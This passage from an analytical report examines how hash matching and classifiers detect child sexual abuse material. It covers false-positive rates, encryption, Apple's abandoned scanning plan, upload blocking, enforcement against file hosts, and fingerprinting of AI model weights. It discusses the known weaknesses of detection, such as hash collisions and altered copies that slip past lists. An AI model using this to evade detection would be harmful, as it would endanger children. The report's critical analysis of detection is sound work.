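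The system has the strongest case as a way to remove known files and limit accidental exposure. It has also had real successes in rescuing children, but there is very little evidence about how many of them depended on a hash match. Critics are right that millions of reports don't amount to millions of protected children. A repeat match can be nearly useless to the police, but it is still worth making because the company removes the file. This suggests that companies should keep matching every upload but send police fewer separate reports about viral files, as Meta already does by grouping reports.

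### When a flag is wrong

Amazon is the clearest example of hash matching going badly wrong. In 2025 it scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and filed 1,098,047 reports of possible known CSAM. Amazon told Grassley that human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the files as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected about 0.5% of hash matches in European messages.

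The match threshold is part of the explanation. Before the full review, an Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" so that it would miss less, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). But the share of matches that are wrong also depends on how rare the real files are. Suppose a company checks a billion files and its software wrongly matches one in 100,000, producing 10,000 false positives. If the software also finds two million genuine copies, about 0.5% of all matches are wrong. If it finds only 40, 99.6% are wrong, though the software is just as accurate. Amazon has not published its threshold or the number of files it scanned, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. Anyone using a similarly tolerant fingerprint to search a huge collection for a few banned AI models would face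 the same problem.

The mistake distorted public statistics for months. NCMEC counted these reports as AI-related because they concerned training data. In January, a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained that the files were not AI-generated, but still described every report as flagging known CSAM. Amazon later retracted nearly 1.1 million of the reports. Without them, the 2025 total is about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 total of 20.5 million rather than above it.

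Amazon was scanning web data, so its false positives did not lead it to accuse any customers. The burden fell on NCMEC and the police, who received more than a million reports that identified no suspect or location. Amazon now has people confirm such matches before it reports them.

A wrong flag on a social network can affect a person much more. When Meta disables an account for a severe child-safety violation, it also tries to disable the person's linked accounts and block new ones from being opened on their devices, so one mistake could cut someone off from both Facebook and Instagram. Meta may also have reported them to NCMEC, and restoring the account would not undo any police inquiry that had already begun. Meta restores some items after appeals, but the number restored is a poor measure of the harm its mistakes cause.

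A classifier's mistakes can be harder for human reviewers to catch than a false match between two unrelated pictures with similar hashes. A reviewer can usually see that the match is wrong by opening the file. A classifier doesn't match the file to a listed original, so a reviewer may need to know who the people in it are and how old they are.

Meta's age classifier looks at a person's profile and activity and may conclude that someone who claims to be an adult is a child. Meta can then report a sexual conversation with that person as child exploitation. NCMEC complained that Meta had not dealt with the classifier's false positives. Meta replied that it had used the tool for years, and that part of the problem was that police couldn't persuade judges to approve further searches because the reports didn't say why Meta thought the person was a minor. Meta has since added more context to its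 reports, and in December 2025 it began to label those in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a child, so that investigators know to be careful. Investigators still can't tell from the label whether the classifier is right.

Accurate detection can harm people too. Someone who forwards a viral abuse video to warn others has still shared an illegal file under US law, and the hash match is correct. Meta says it may leave the account open if the person does not seem to have acted maliciously. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* points out that teenagers who consensually share sexual pictures of themselves can also fall under laws aimed mainly at predators. Classifiers are more likely than hash lists to find these pictures because most of them are new. In both cases the detection is correct, and only a person who considers the circumstances can prevent a disproportionate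 punishment.

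## Encrypted messages and scanning on the user's device

Hash matching can only run where software can read the file, which on most platforms is the company's server. With end-to-end encryption, the server passes on a photograph it can't read, because the sender's device has scrambled it with a key that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold.

The company could still hash the encrypted bytes, but the hashes would match nothing on the list. Encrypted data looks random, so a perceptual hash has no pattern of light and dark to measure. A cryptographic hash fails too, because the same photograph encrypts to different bytes each time it is sent. To compare the files, software has to run on the sender's device before encryption or on the recipient's device after decryption.

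Major services that still offer end-to-end encryption include Facebook Messenger, Apple's iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal, according to Information Age's *Instagram ditches end-to-end encryption*. Instagram offered it as an option from 2023 until Meta removed it on 8 May 2026. Meta said few people used it, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026). The Global Encryption Coalition, whose members include Mozilla, replied that Meta should have made it the default instead. If few people used the option, removing it probably won't add many reports.

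### How many reports were lost

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of that 15.7 million fall came from a change in how Meta packaged its reports. Meta also began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024, but encryption could explain at most the rest of the fall.

Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, gave Congress the figures needed to separate the two causes. She is NCMEC's chief legal officer. In March 2024 Meta began bundling reports about the same viral event. When NCMEC counted the incidents inside the bundles separately, the total for 2024 was 29.2 million. The fall therefore has two parts:

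- Bundling accounts for about 8.7 million (29.2 million minus 20.5 million), or 55%.
- A drop in the number of incidents reported accounts for about 7 million (36.2 million minus 29.2 million), or 45%.

Any effect of encryption is in the second part. Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after NCMEC allowed for bundling and for Meta's decision to stop reporting a few images that broke its rules but weren't illegal. NCMEC estimates that this decision removed at most 200,000 reports.

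Souras calls encryption "the most probable factor" in the drop, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. Her figure for Facebook doesn't separate Messenger from public posts. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each filed at least 20% fewer reports than the year before, and NCMEC couldn't explain why, so some of Facebook's drop may have had other causes. But Messenger's encryption was incomplete for the first half of 2024, so that year's figures may understate its full effect.

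The 2025 total doesn't settle the question, because the REPORT Act had greatly increased reports of online enticement. Monthly figures from Meta that separate Messenger from public posts would show whether the fall followed the spread of encryption.

Souras also told Congress that every lost report could represent a child whom nobody will identify or rescue. That could be true of any one report, but a drop of seven million reports doesn't mean the loss of as many investigations. Available estimates suggest that few of the reports that reach American task forces lead to an arrest.

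### What providers can find without reading messages

Platforms that encrypt messages can still report some abuse imagery. WhatsApp encrypts messages by default, yet it was among the four platforms that reported most in 2023 and the top three in 2024, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*. A company can check anything the encryption doesn't cover, which on WhatsApp includes profile and group photos. Users can also report messages they receive, and their device then sends the company a readable copy.

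The company needs to know that the person reporting a message didn't invent it. One solution is message franking, in which the sender's device attaches a cryptographic seal to each message and the server stamps the seal without being able to read the message. If the recipient reports the message, the company can check that it matches the seal.

Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) lists this technique alongside the analysis of behaviour, social networks and metadata (information such as who messages whom and how often). Metadata can help to find grooming, because an adult who suddenly writes to dozens of unconnected children can look suspicious whatever the messages contain. It is a poor way to find known files, because sending an abuse image can look the same as sending a holiday photograph. User reports are also unlikely to help when both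 people want to exchange the image.

### Apple's plan for the iPhone

In August 2021 Apple proposed to move part of the matching onto the phone. The plan covered only photographs that users were uploading to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple could read these photographs at the time, but it wanted to find known CSAM without examining everyone's pictures. The process, which Apple (2021) described in a security review, had six steps:

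1. Child-safety organisations supplied hashes. Apple would use only those that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently.
2. Apple "blinded" the list, meaning that it encrypted the hashes so that phones could use them but not read them. It would include the same list in every copy of the operating system worldwide.
3. Before each upload, the phone computed the photograph's NeuralHash and compared it with the blinded list. A cryptographic method called private set intersection hid the result from the phone.
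4. The phone created a safety voucher, an encrypted package containing the result, the hash and a reduced version of the photograph, such as a low-resolution copy. It uploaded the voucher with the photograph.
5. Apple's server could read the vouchers for matching photographs only after the account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. It could never read the others.
6. Above the threshold, the server checked the reduced pictures with a second perceptual hash. Apple's reviewers then looked at them. If they confirmed CSAM, they disabled the account and reported it to NCMEC.

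Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains the threshold with an example of secret sharing, a way to divide a key into pieces. If someone splits a secret into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, any ten shares can rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it. In Apple's system, each matching photograph supplied one share. Phones also sent dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the real matches in accounts below the threshold.

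Apple chose the number 30 to make a false accusation extremely unlikely. In tests against NCMEC's list, it found three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. For its calculation, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photographs. Apple called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured rate.

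If false matches are independent of each other, the chance of at least 30 in one account is:

P = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, added up for k = 30, 31, 32 and so on

Here λ is the number of photographs multiplied by the error rate. An account with five million photographs would have λ = 5, and P would be about 1 in 35 trillion, well below Apple's limit of one in a trillion.

However, the photographs in one person's library are not independent. A parent may have hundreds of similar pictures of the same child, so if one resembles a listed image, others may too. NeuralHash's later false matches between faces make this a realistic concern. In that case, the second hash and the human reviewers would have mattered more than the threshold.

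The threshold also meant that Apple wouldn't have noticed someone with only a few listed images. In the SafeToNet Foundation podcast, Farid said offenders typically trade in hundreds or thousands of images, so the threshold might still have caught many collections. But with ordinary server matching, a single match can lead to a warrant and the discovery of the rest. Apple's plan gave up some of these cases to protect privacy.

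### Why Apple dropped it

More than 90 civil society groups, including New America's technology institute, urged Apple to abandon the plan, according to the think tank's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*. The institute feared the plan would create a framework for mass surveillance. Researchers soon showed that they could make harmless pictures whose NeuralHash matched that of an unrelated image. Apple paused the plan, then ended it in December 2022.

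Apple gave its fullest explanation in a reply to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted it to search iCloud for CSAM. Apple (2023) concluded that it couldn't carry out the plan without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Its reasons were:

- Scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit.
- A tool for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others, such as political or religious material, and to search encrypted messages.
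- A system designed for one government could lead other countries to require it for new types of data.
- Scanning on other platforms had brought innocent parents under suspicion over ordinary pictures of their babies.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others against the 2021 plan. The first applies more to scanning on servers, because the plan kept Apple from learning anything about photographs that didn't match. The fourth is mainly a problem with classifiers, since a parent's new photograph isn't on any hash list. The other two apply directly. Apple promised in 2021 to refuse any request to add other content to the list, but that promise offers little protection if a government makes the addition compulsory. Apple seems to have accepted this by 2023.

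Apple did keep some checks on the device. Its Communication Safety feature warns children when they receive or try to send nude images, and Apple says the processing happens on the device and gives the company no access to the content. NeuralHash also remains on Apple's devices, though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Apple hasn't disclosed its current function.

Two women sued Apple in 2024 for failing to look for CSAM on iCloud. Images of their childhood abuse had circulated for years. The women sought to represent 2,680 people and estimated damages at up to $32.8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many claims over content their users post. She wrote that lawmakers, rather than her court, could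 fix the problem.

The plaintiffs had argued that the lack of scanning was a defect in Apple's product. The court rejected this argument because a detection tool has to review users' content, so requiring one would treat Apple as a publisher, which Section 230 prevents (ruling excerpted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, 2026). The plaintiffs may appeal, and West Virginia's similar case was still under way when Maruf and Duffy (2026) reported the ruling in *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*.

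### Blocking a file without reporting it

The IWF now promotes a simpler method called upload prevention. According to IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos*, software checks each file against a hash list before the user sends it and blocks any match. A trusted body such as the IWF would maintain the list. In the version Child Safety in Europe describes, the device does not report matches to moderators or the police.

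This protects privacy better than Apple's plan, but police get no lead, and a child still being abused may get no help. The method only stops known files from spreading, which is the part of hash matching with the best evidence behind it. A company could add reporting later, but that would remove much of the privacy advantage.

Where to keep the list is a practical problem. A list of 12.1 million PhotoDNA hashes, at 144 bytes each, would take up about 1.7 gigabytes on every phone. The app could instead send each photograph's hash to a server, but the hash might reveal roughly what the picture looks like. Apple partly addressed this problem by blinding its list. It also hid the match result from users to protect the list from misuse, which an app can't do if it visibly blocks a file.

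Little public evidence shows how well the method would work on a large service. The IWF tested a tool with the software company Cyacomb in an enclosed environment that simulated private messaging. The IWF said the tool had potential but needed other measures alongside it. Its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, later called upload prevention "proven to work" in the IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’*. The test supports the claim that software can block known files before encryption, but it can't show how often the software would make mistakes on hundreds of millions of phones.

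The IWF wants governments to require upload prevention on encrypted services, and 88% of British adults in a survey it published agreed. Heise online's *Missing Link* reports that a group of campaigners in the EU has offered upload prevention as a compromise for services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the EU's temporary exemption excludes encrypted messages, although the previous one permitted client-side scanning.

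### Does it leave encryption intact?

In *Separating fact from fiction* (2026), Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, argues that scanning on the user's device doesn't break encryption. He is right about the mathematics, because if the device checks a photograph and then encrypts it normally, neither the company nor an eavesdropper can read the message in transit.

But people also use encrypted services because they expect nobody else to inspect what they send. Upload prevention largely meets that expectation if the check stays on the device and nobody learns the result. Apple's plan would have met it less well, because reviewers could see versions of matching photographs once an account passed the threshold. So when a company claims that encryption stays intact, users can tell little about their privacy until it specifies what leaves the device.

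Supporters also compare the checks to antivirus software, which looks for the signatures of known malicious files. Farid adds that email services already scan attachments for viruses. The methods are similar, but antivirus software protects the device's owner, who can usually turn it off, while a compulsory CSAM check restricts the owner to protect children. Many laws restrict people to protect others, so the check may be justified, but by the harm to children rather than by its similarity to antivirus software. Proposed checks built into AI chips raise the same question of who should control a device.

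Sexton also makes matching sound more certain than it is. He says that if two signatures match, the files match. That is almost always true of the cryptographic hashes he describes at that point, but it is less certain with the perceptual hashes that an encrypted service would need to catch altered copies.

### Could the search be widened?

Leading critics of client-side scanning include Abelson and colleagues and researchers who have signed open letters. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise the main objections: scanning could enable mass surveillance, discourage people from speaking freely, and later be extended to political dissent or to identifying journalists and whistleblowers.

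Client-side scanning puts a search tool on the devices of people whom nobody suspects. Server scanning also checks everyone, but only the files they send to a company. Apple limited its plan to photos being uploaded to iCloud and said the phone would hash nothing if the user turned iCloud Photos off. A later software update could have removed this limit.

The same software could search for other content, so Sexton's claim that the technology "cannot be used to facilitate mass surveillance" is too strong. Apple's safeguards would have made secret changes harder. Every user would have received the same list, outside auditors could have checked where its entries came from, and a government that wanted to find a protest image would have needed to get it onto two countries' lists and influence Apple's reviewers.

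These safeguards would do less against a law or court order that openly required a wider search, like the order that extended BT's website blocking to a piracy site. Once scanning software is on every phone, a messaging company can still object to a wider search, but it can no longer tell a government that it has no means of searching private messages.

Scanning wouldn't necessarily be widened to other material. Blocking uploads without reporting them would be a poor way to identify dissidents, because nobody would learn who had tried to send a file. It could still be used for censorship, by stopping people from sharing a banned picture. The risk depends on whether a country's courts and legislature would prevent an order to widen the scanning, and people in some countries have much less reason than others to trust them to do so.

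### Can the hashes withstand inspection?

A company that puts the check on users' phones can't rely on keeping the hash function secret, because anyone who can examine the software can examine the function. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the copy of NeuralHash they tested from an iPhone. Such inspection can lead to improvements, and Apple told them it was investigating solutions.

The critics are right that existing perceptual hashes have not held up well, but the consequences depend on what happens after a match. Under Apple's plan, a single false match would have revealed nothing to the company, and human reviewers could have rejected a group of false matches. With upload prevention, a single false match immediately blocks an innocent photograph, and no moderator can check it unless the user agrees to show it. The user can't send the picture but doesn't face a police report.

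It is very uncertain how often the software would wrongly block a photograph. If people sent a billion photographs a day through a service, it would wrongly block about 30 of them at the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash, and about 590,000 at the rate calculated from the celebrity photographs for PhotoDNA with a threshold of 150. The first figure comes from the company that designed the system, and the second is close to a worst case. An independent test using a real hash list and the kinds of photographs people send would narrow this range.

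## Services that do not scan and files that are on no list

A court or regulator can put pressure on Apple and Meta, whether or not they encrypt messages. Abuse imagery also circulates in places where no company can check files, and on small services whose owners have never tried to. Even a provider that checks every upload will miss a file that nobody has reviewed yet.

### How much there is where nobody checks

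The Tor network hides where a website is hosted and who visits it by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. This protects newspapers' sources and people living under censorship. But a hotline usually can't find out who hosts a site on Tor, so it has nobody to send a removal notice to.

Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, measured how many of Tor's websites share CSAM. They collected text from 176,683 site addresses between 2018 and 2023 and took a sample of 10,000 for each year. After removing duplicates, they judged the sites by reading the text of a random selection, searching for certain phrases, and using a statistical classifier. For 2023, the three methods gave results between 16.2% and 23.8%. The researchers conclude that about a fifth of the sites share CSAM.

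A survey of 1,171 Tor sites found 17.6% in 2013, so a decade of progress on large platforms may have changed little on Tor. But this comparison is rough, because a 2014 estimate was only about half as high. The share of sites also doesn't show how many files they hold or how many people visit them. The researchers analysed text rather than pictures, so they couldn't tell how many of the files were already on a hash list.

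They also found that users explicitly looked for CSAM in 11.1% of 110 million search sessions on one Tor search engine. Only five of the 26 most visited search engines on the network tried to block it. Three engines show only links to self-help programmes to people who search for it. In a survey of people who had made such searches, 48.1% of those who answered the question said they wanted to stop, though people who agree to fill in a survey may be unusually willing to change. Showing self-help links can be done without anyone first finding or removing the files.

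Peer-to-peer networks have no central store, because users' computers send files directly to each other. Nurmi and colleagues cite research that had found CSAM to be widespread on them by 2011. No provider can block a file on these networks, but hashes can still help police catch offenders. File-sharing programs commonly identify each file by a cryptographic hash, so investigators can search for listed files and trace the internet addresses of people offering them. Catching one offender still leaves the file available from everyone else who has it.

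On Mastodon, a decentralised social network, anyone can run a server, and each administrator decides whether to check images. The servers exchange posts with each other. In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory used PhotoDNA to check about 325,000 public posts from large Mastodon servers over two days. They found 112 matches with known CSAM, or about one for every 2,900 posts. An administrator who finds such a post can delete it, but copies may remain on other servers that have already received it.

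The IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report* gives figures from a pilot of Image Intercept, the IWF's matching tool for organisations that aren't members. The tool scanned 12.6 million items and matched 16,339 of them with known CSAM, about one in 770. Microsoft identified only about one in 370,000 of the items it processed in 2024. Much of this gap may come from the kinds of service that join such a pilot, and some of the matches may be errors unless people checked every one. Still, a large company's average is a poor guide to what a small service may be storing.

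### Small hosts and files that come straight back

In 2025 the IWF took action against 310,437 web addresses on 7,268 domains (separately named sites). The number of domains was 20% higher than in 2024. Image hosts, which store pictures for display on other websites, accounted for 77% of the total. People who post in forums often store their pictures on an image host, so removing one stored file can make it disappear from many forums.

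A few busy sites can account for a large part of these figures. About 63% of the addresses were in EU countries, on 1,841 domains, an average of roughly 106 addresses per domain compared with about 21 elsewhere. A country's total can rise or fall sharply when a single site moves, closes or starts matching uploads.

Cooperative hosts remove files quickly. The IWF sent 163 notices to hosts in Britain in 2025, and the hosts removed 88% of the material within 24 hours. But the IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Website Types* describes people uploading the same thousands of files, in the same order, almost immediately after analysts have had them removed. Analysts already know these files, so a host that checked uploads against the IWF's list would probably stop most of them.

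Whole sites return too. The IWF's *Domain Analysis* tracks sites dedicated to CSAM that come back with the same name but a different ending, such as example.net instead of example.com. By the end of 2025, the 133 names on its list had returned 514 times in all, or nearly four times each. This average exaggerates how persistent a typical site is, because the IWF lists a name only after it has returned twice. But the count leaves out sites that return with a slightly different name, which analysts see regularly.

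The same data give some reason to doubt that every closed site moves. The number of site names dedicated to selling or distributing CSAM for profit fell from 2,554 in 2024 to 1,876 in 2025. The fall came from one domain ending, where the number dropped from 719 to 34. The total under all other endings stayed at about 1,840. The number under one of these rose from three to 124, so some operators may have moved there, but if all of them had moved to other endings, the total should have grown by several hundred. This is weak evidence, since the operators may have gone somewhere the IWF didn't look.

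### What pressure on these services achieves

Ofcom began investigating file hosts on 17 March 2025, the day Britain's duties on illegal content took effect. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) gives the position of ten services as of 21 April 2026:

| What happened | Services | How Ofcom handled the case |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adopted perceptual hash matching | 3 | Talks with the provider, without a formal investigation |
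| The provider blocked UK users | 4 | Investigations closed |
| The service became unavailable in the UK and, as far as Ofcom knows, elsewhere | 2 | Investigations closed |
| No final outcome | 1 | Investigation still open |

All three services that adopted matching did so without a formal investigation, and none of the seven under investigation had adopted it. This suggests that regulatory pressure works best on companies that want to keep their British users. It doesn't prove that investigations drive services away, because Ofcom dealt informally with providers that cooperated. Ofcom also persuaded the provider of another file-transfer service to reassess its risk.

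When a service blocks British users, the files stay online for everyone else. *UK online safety watchdog’s pragmatic enforcement stance leaves room for doubt* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports warnings that people can easily get around such blocks, and Ofcom says the blocks do not fully solve the problem. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in Britain. But Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* explains that neither the regulator nor the British courts can shut a website down worldwide. Collecting fines abroad is also difficult, and some providers have deliberately registered in countries that require little information about a company's owners or activities.

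Ofcom learned that two services under investigation were redirecting users to a third file host. It raised its concerns with that host, which then reassessed its risk and introduced hash matching to check for known images. Some of the redirected users may have since moved on to other services.

Police can sometimes shut down a whole service. In March 2025 German and Dutch authorities seized the server of Kidflix, a streaming site for CSAM. Europol reported that 1.8 million users had logged on over the previous three years. By the time it announced the operation in April, police had identified 1,393 suspects, made 79 arrests and protected 39 children. These are substantial results for a single site, but the suspects amounted to fewer than one in a thousand users, though some people may have had several accounts. Nobody seems to have measured where the other users went.

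Many users probably looked for a replacement. *Unravelling the dynamics of child sexual exploitation material circulation* (Divakarmurthy, Requião da Cunha and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from a Brazilian police operation on Tor and found that users strongly preferred certain categories and followed regular daily patterns. Such users seem much more committed than someone who forwards a viral video in outrage. Closing a site can still cut them off for a while and give the police evidence, even if the files don't disappear.

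Hash matching would have recognised only some of the videos on Kidflix. According to Europol, users uploaded about 91,000 different videos, roughly 3.5 an hour, and many were new to the police.

### One video in more than 800 versions

An altered copy can also go undetected if it differs too much from the original on the list. The video of the 2019 Christchurch attack is the best-documented case of many people altering and re-uploading one file at the same time. Facebook said soon afterwards that the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and the video had about 4,000 in total before it was removed. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them at upload and removed the other 300,000 after they had reached the site.

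Facebook eventually found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. A perceptual hash can cover many small changes, but someone still had to find each version that the existing hashes missed before the software could block further copies of it. This was manageable because there were far fewer versions than copies, with an average of nearly 1,900 removed copies per version.

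The 80% blocked at upload can't be applied directly to CSAM, because Facebook was making an exceptional effort against one video that was in the news around the world, and many people who shared it had probably never tried to share a banned file before. But the count of versions is relevant to any list of files that people can modify, including AI models. If every modified copy needs its own entry, the list is always behind, and how far behind depends on how quickly people make new versions and how soon someone reports them.

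### Images made with AI

An AI-generated image may not be a version of any earlier file. Analysts can review it and list its hash as usual, and matching will then catch copies. But someone with an image generator can make a new image instead of sharing an old one, and if the old one never appears again, its listed hash will have nothing to match.

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which reported possible CSAM in training data but gave no usable information about offenders or victims. More than 182,000 of the others, less than 1% of all reports NCMEC received that year, involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. Since 2023, NCMEC has categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM, and more than 275 victims of such material have been identified.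 A picture made with AI can harm a real child, for example when someone alters a photograph of a classmate or an existing image of abuse.

Another widely quoted figure probably comes from the same reports. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) cites research by Childlight, a child-safety institute in Edinburgh, which puts AI-related reports at about 4,700 in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The second number is about equal to NCMEC's total minus Amazon's reports. Debi Fry, Childlight's director of data, cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase.

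In 2025 the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that its analysts confirmed as criminal, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, more than 260 times as many as in 2024.

These two growth rates imply that the number of AI-generated still images fell. The IWF's figures suggest about 7,000 images and 13 videos in 2024, and about 4,600 images in 2025. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, all of the growth in 2025 came from video. IWF (2026) then reports that it found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the half-year figure as 6,310.

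A count can change like this when analysts find one large collection or search in different places. IWF warns that its data don't measure how common the material is worldwide. The true number could also be higher because realistic images are hard to identify as AI-generated. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says the distinction between AI-generated and traditional abuse material became less clear during 2025, and that some offenders use models based on the likenesses of known victims. If an analyst mistakes a generated image for a photograph, police may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and the opposite mistake could leave a real child without help.

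### What a classifier can and can't establish

Companies use classifiers to find new material, whether photographed or generated. A classifier is trained on examples to recognize abuse imagery, and it scores each new file for how likely it is to be CSAM. The company sets a cut-off score above which it will act or ask a person to look. A lower cut-off finds more CSAM but also flags more innocent files.

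Independent error rates for these tools are hard to find. The Tech Coalition published a response on whether detection tools are effective, but it gives no error rates. The scientists who wrote to EU lawmakers in December 2026 put the error rate at a few per cent or more.

As in Amazon's scan of training data, the effect of such a rate depends on how rare CSAM is among the files a company checks. The phrase filter that Nurmi and colleagues used on Tor, which judged text rather than images, recognised 85.4% of the sites that shared CSAM and correctly passed 98.6% of those that didn't. If a fifth of all sites share CSAM, about 6% of the filter's flags are wrong. On a network like Mastodon, where about one post in 2,900 matched known CSAM, a filter with the same error rates would correctly flag about 290 posts in a million and wrongly flag about 14,000, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

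An image classifier might be much more accurate than this, and a company could set a stricter cut-off. But CSAM is rare enough on most services that even a small error rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Hash matching has the same problem in principle, but its error rate is usually far lower. A classifier is therefore better for choosing which files a person should look at than for deciding by itself whether to block an account or call the police.

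The law partly reflects this difference. Under the EU's temporary regulation, a person must confirm suspected new material, but not known material, before a company reports it. In the United States, *Miller* let police open matched files without a warrant, but its reasoning doesn't apply to a file flagged only by a classifier, because it may be that no one at the company has seen any copy of it. Unless an employee looked at the file before the company reported it, the police would probably need a warrant.

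Britain is moving towards requiring both methods. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November, announced stronger rules. According to IBTimes UK, more services would have to use hash matching, and some would also have to use automated tools to look for previously unknown material. Services would have to ban users who generate, upload or share CSAM, and relevant services would have to match known terrorist content. The rules should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

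Classifiers can also make hash lists more useful. When a classifier flags a new image and a reviewer confirms it, an organisation such as NCMEC can add the image's hash to a list, and other companies can then recognise copies without repeating the difficult judgement. This works well for new photographs and videos that people go on to share. It helps much less with generated images that appear only once, because a classifier, and usually a person too, must assess each one.

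## Recognising a known model from its weights

A company could try to recognise a known AI model by checking the cryptographic hash of each uploaded weight file against a list, the method used for images with NCMEC's first hash lists. As with images, this would miss any copy that differs by even one bit.

People change model files all the time without wanting to hide anything:

- Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, adjusts many of the weights slightly.
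- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them.
- Converting a model to another file format lays out the same numbers differently and may also round them.

Each of these produces a file with a new hash, so a cryptographic hash can't trace a model's descendants, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces*. A hash would still catch people who upload an exact copy.

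Uploaders' labels don't help much either. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name the model that a new one came from, but the site neither requires nor checks this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent. To find the descendants of a banned model, a host would need a weight fingerprint, a statistical summary of the weights that stays similar after ordinary changes.

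### How modelDNA works

Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent researchers, built modelDNA to find out which base model an upload descends from. A base model is one that a developer trained from scratch and others then adapt. The tool works as follows:

1. It reads the index at the start of the model file, which lists each matrix (table of weights) and its position.
2. It picks 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix, about half a million weights in all. The choice depends only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
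3. It downloads only these blocks and a few small parts of the file. For a model with seven billion weights, this means 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.
4. It computes four kinds of statistics and compares them with those of 37 known base models.
5. It converts the results into a probability and a verdict.

The four kinds of statistics are:

- how widely the weights in each layer vary, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last
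- the model's short lists of scaling factors and offsets
- the sampled weights themselves, which the tool compares position by position
- the 32 largest singular values of certain matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions

To compare the sampled weights, the tool uses the cosine, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

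cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …))

The cosine of the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. The cosine of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) is 0, and that of two identical lists is 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a quantised copy of Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. modelDNA downloaded 149 MB of the copy's 4.4 GB file, or about 3.4%. It turned the rounded numbers back into approximate weights, undid a reordering that the file format had introduced, and compared the weights with those of the original. The cosine similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

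Both results make sense mathematically. If the rounding errors are random, a cosine of 0.998 means the errors are typically about 6% as large as the weights. For two unrelated lists of half a million random numbers, the cosine would typically be within about 0.001 of zero. The gap is so wide that a small sample of weights is enough to tell a copy from an unrelated model.

The tool reports a match if the combined probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the models may belong to the same family. It can return eight verdicts, including exact copy, quantised copy, fine-tune, likely merge and insufficient evidence. If the tool can't compute one of the statistics, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence can't create a match.

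These settings are cautious because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. They cite a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Readers need such figures to interpret a score like 0.927, so modelDNA shows them beside each result.

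### What its test shows

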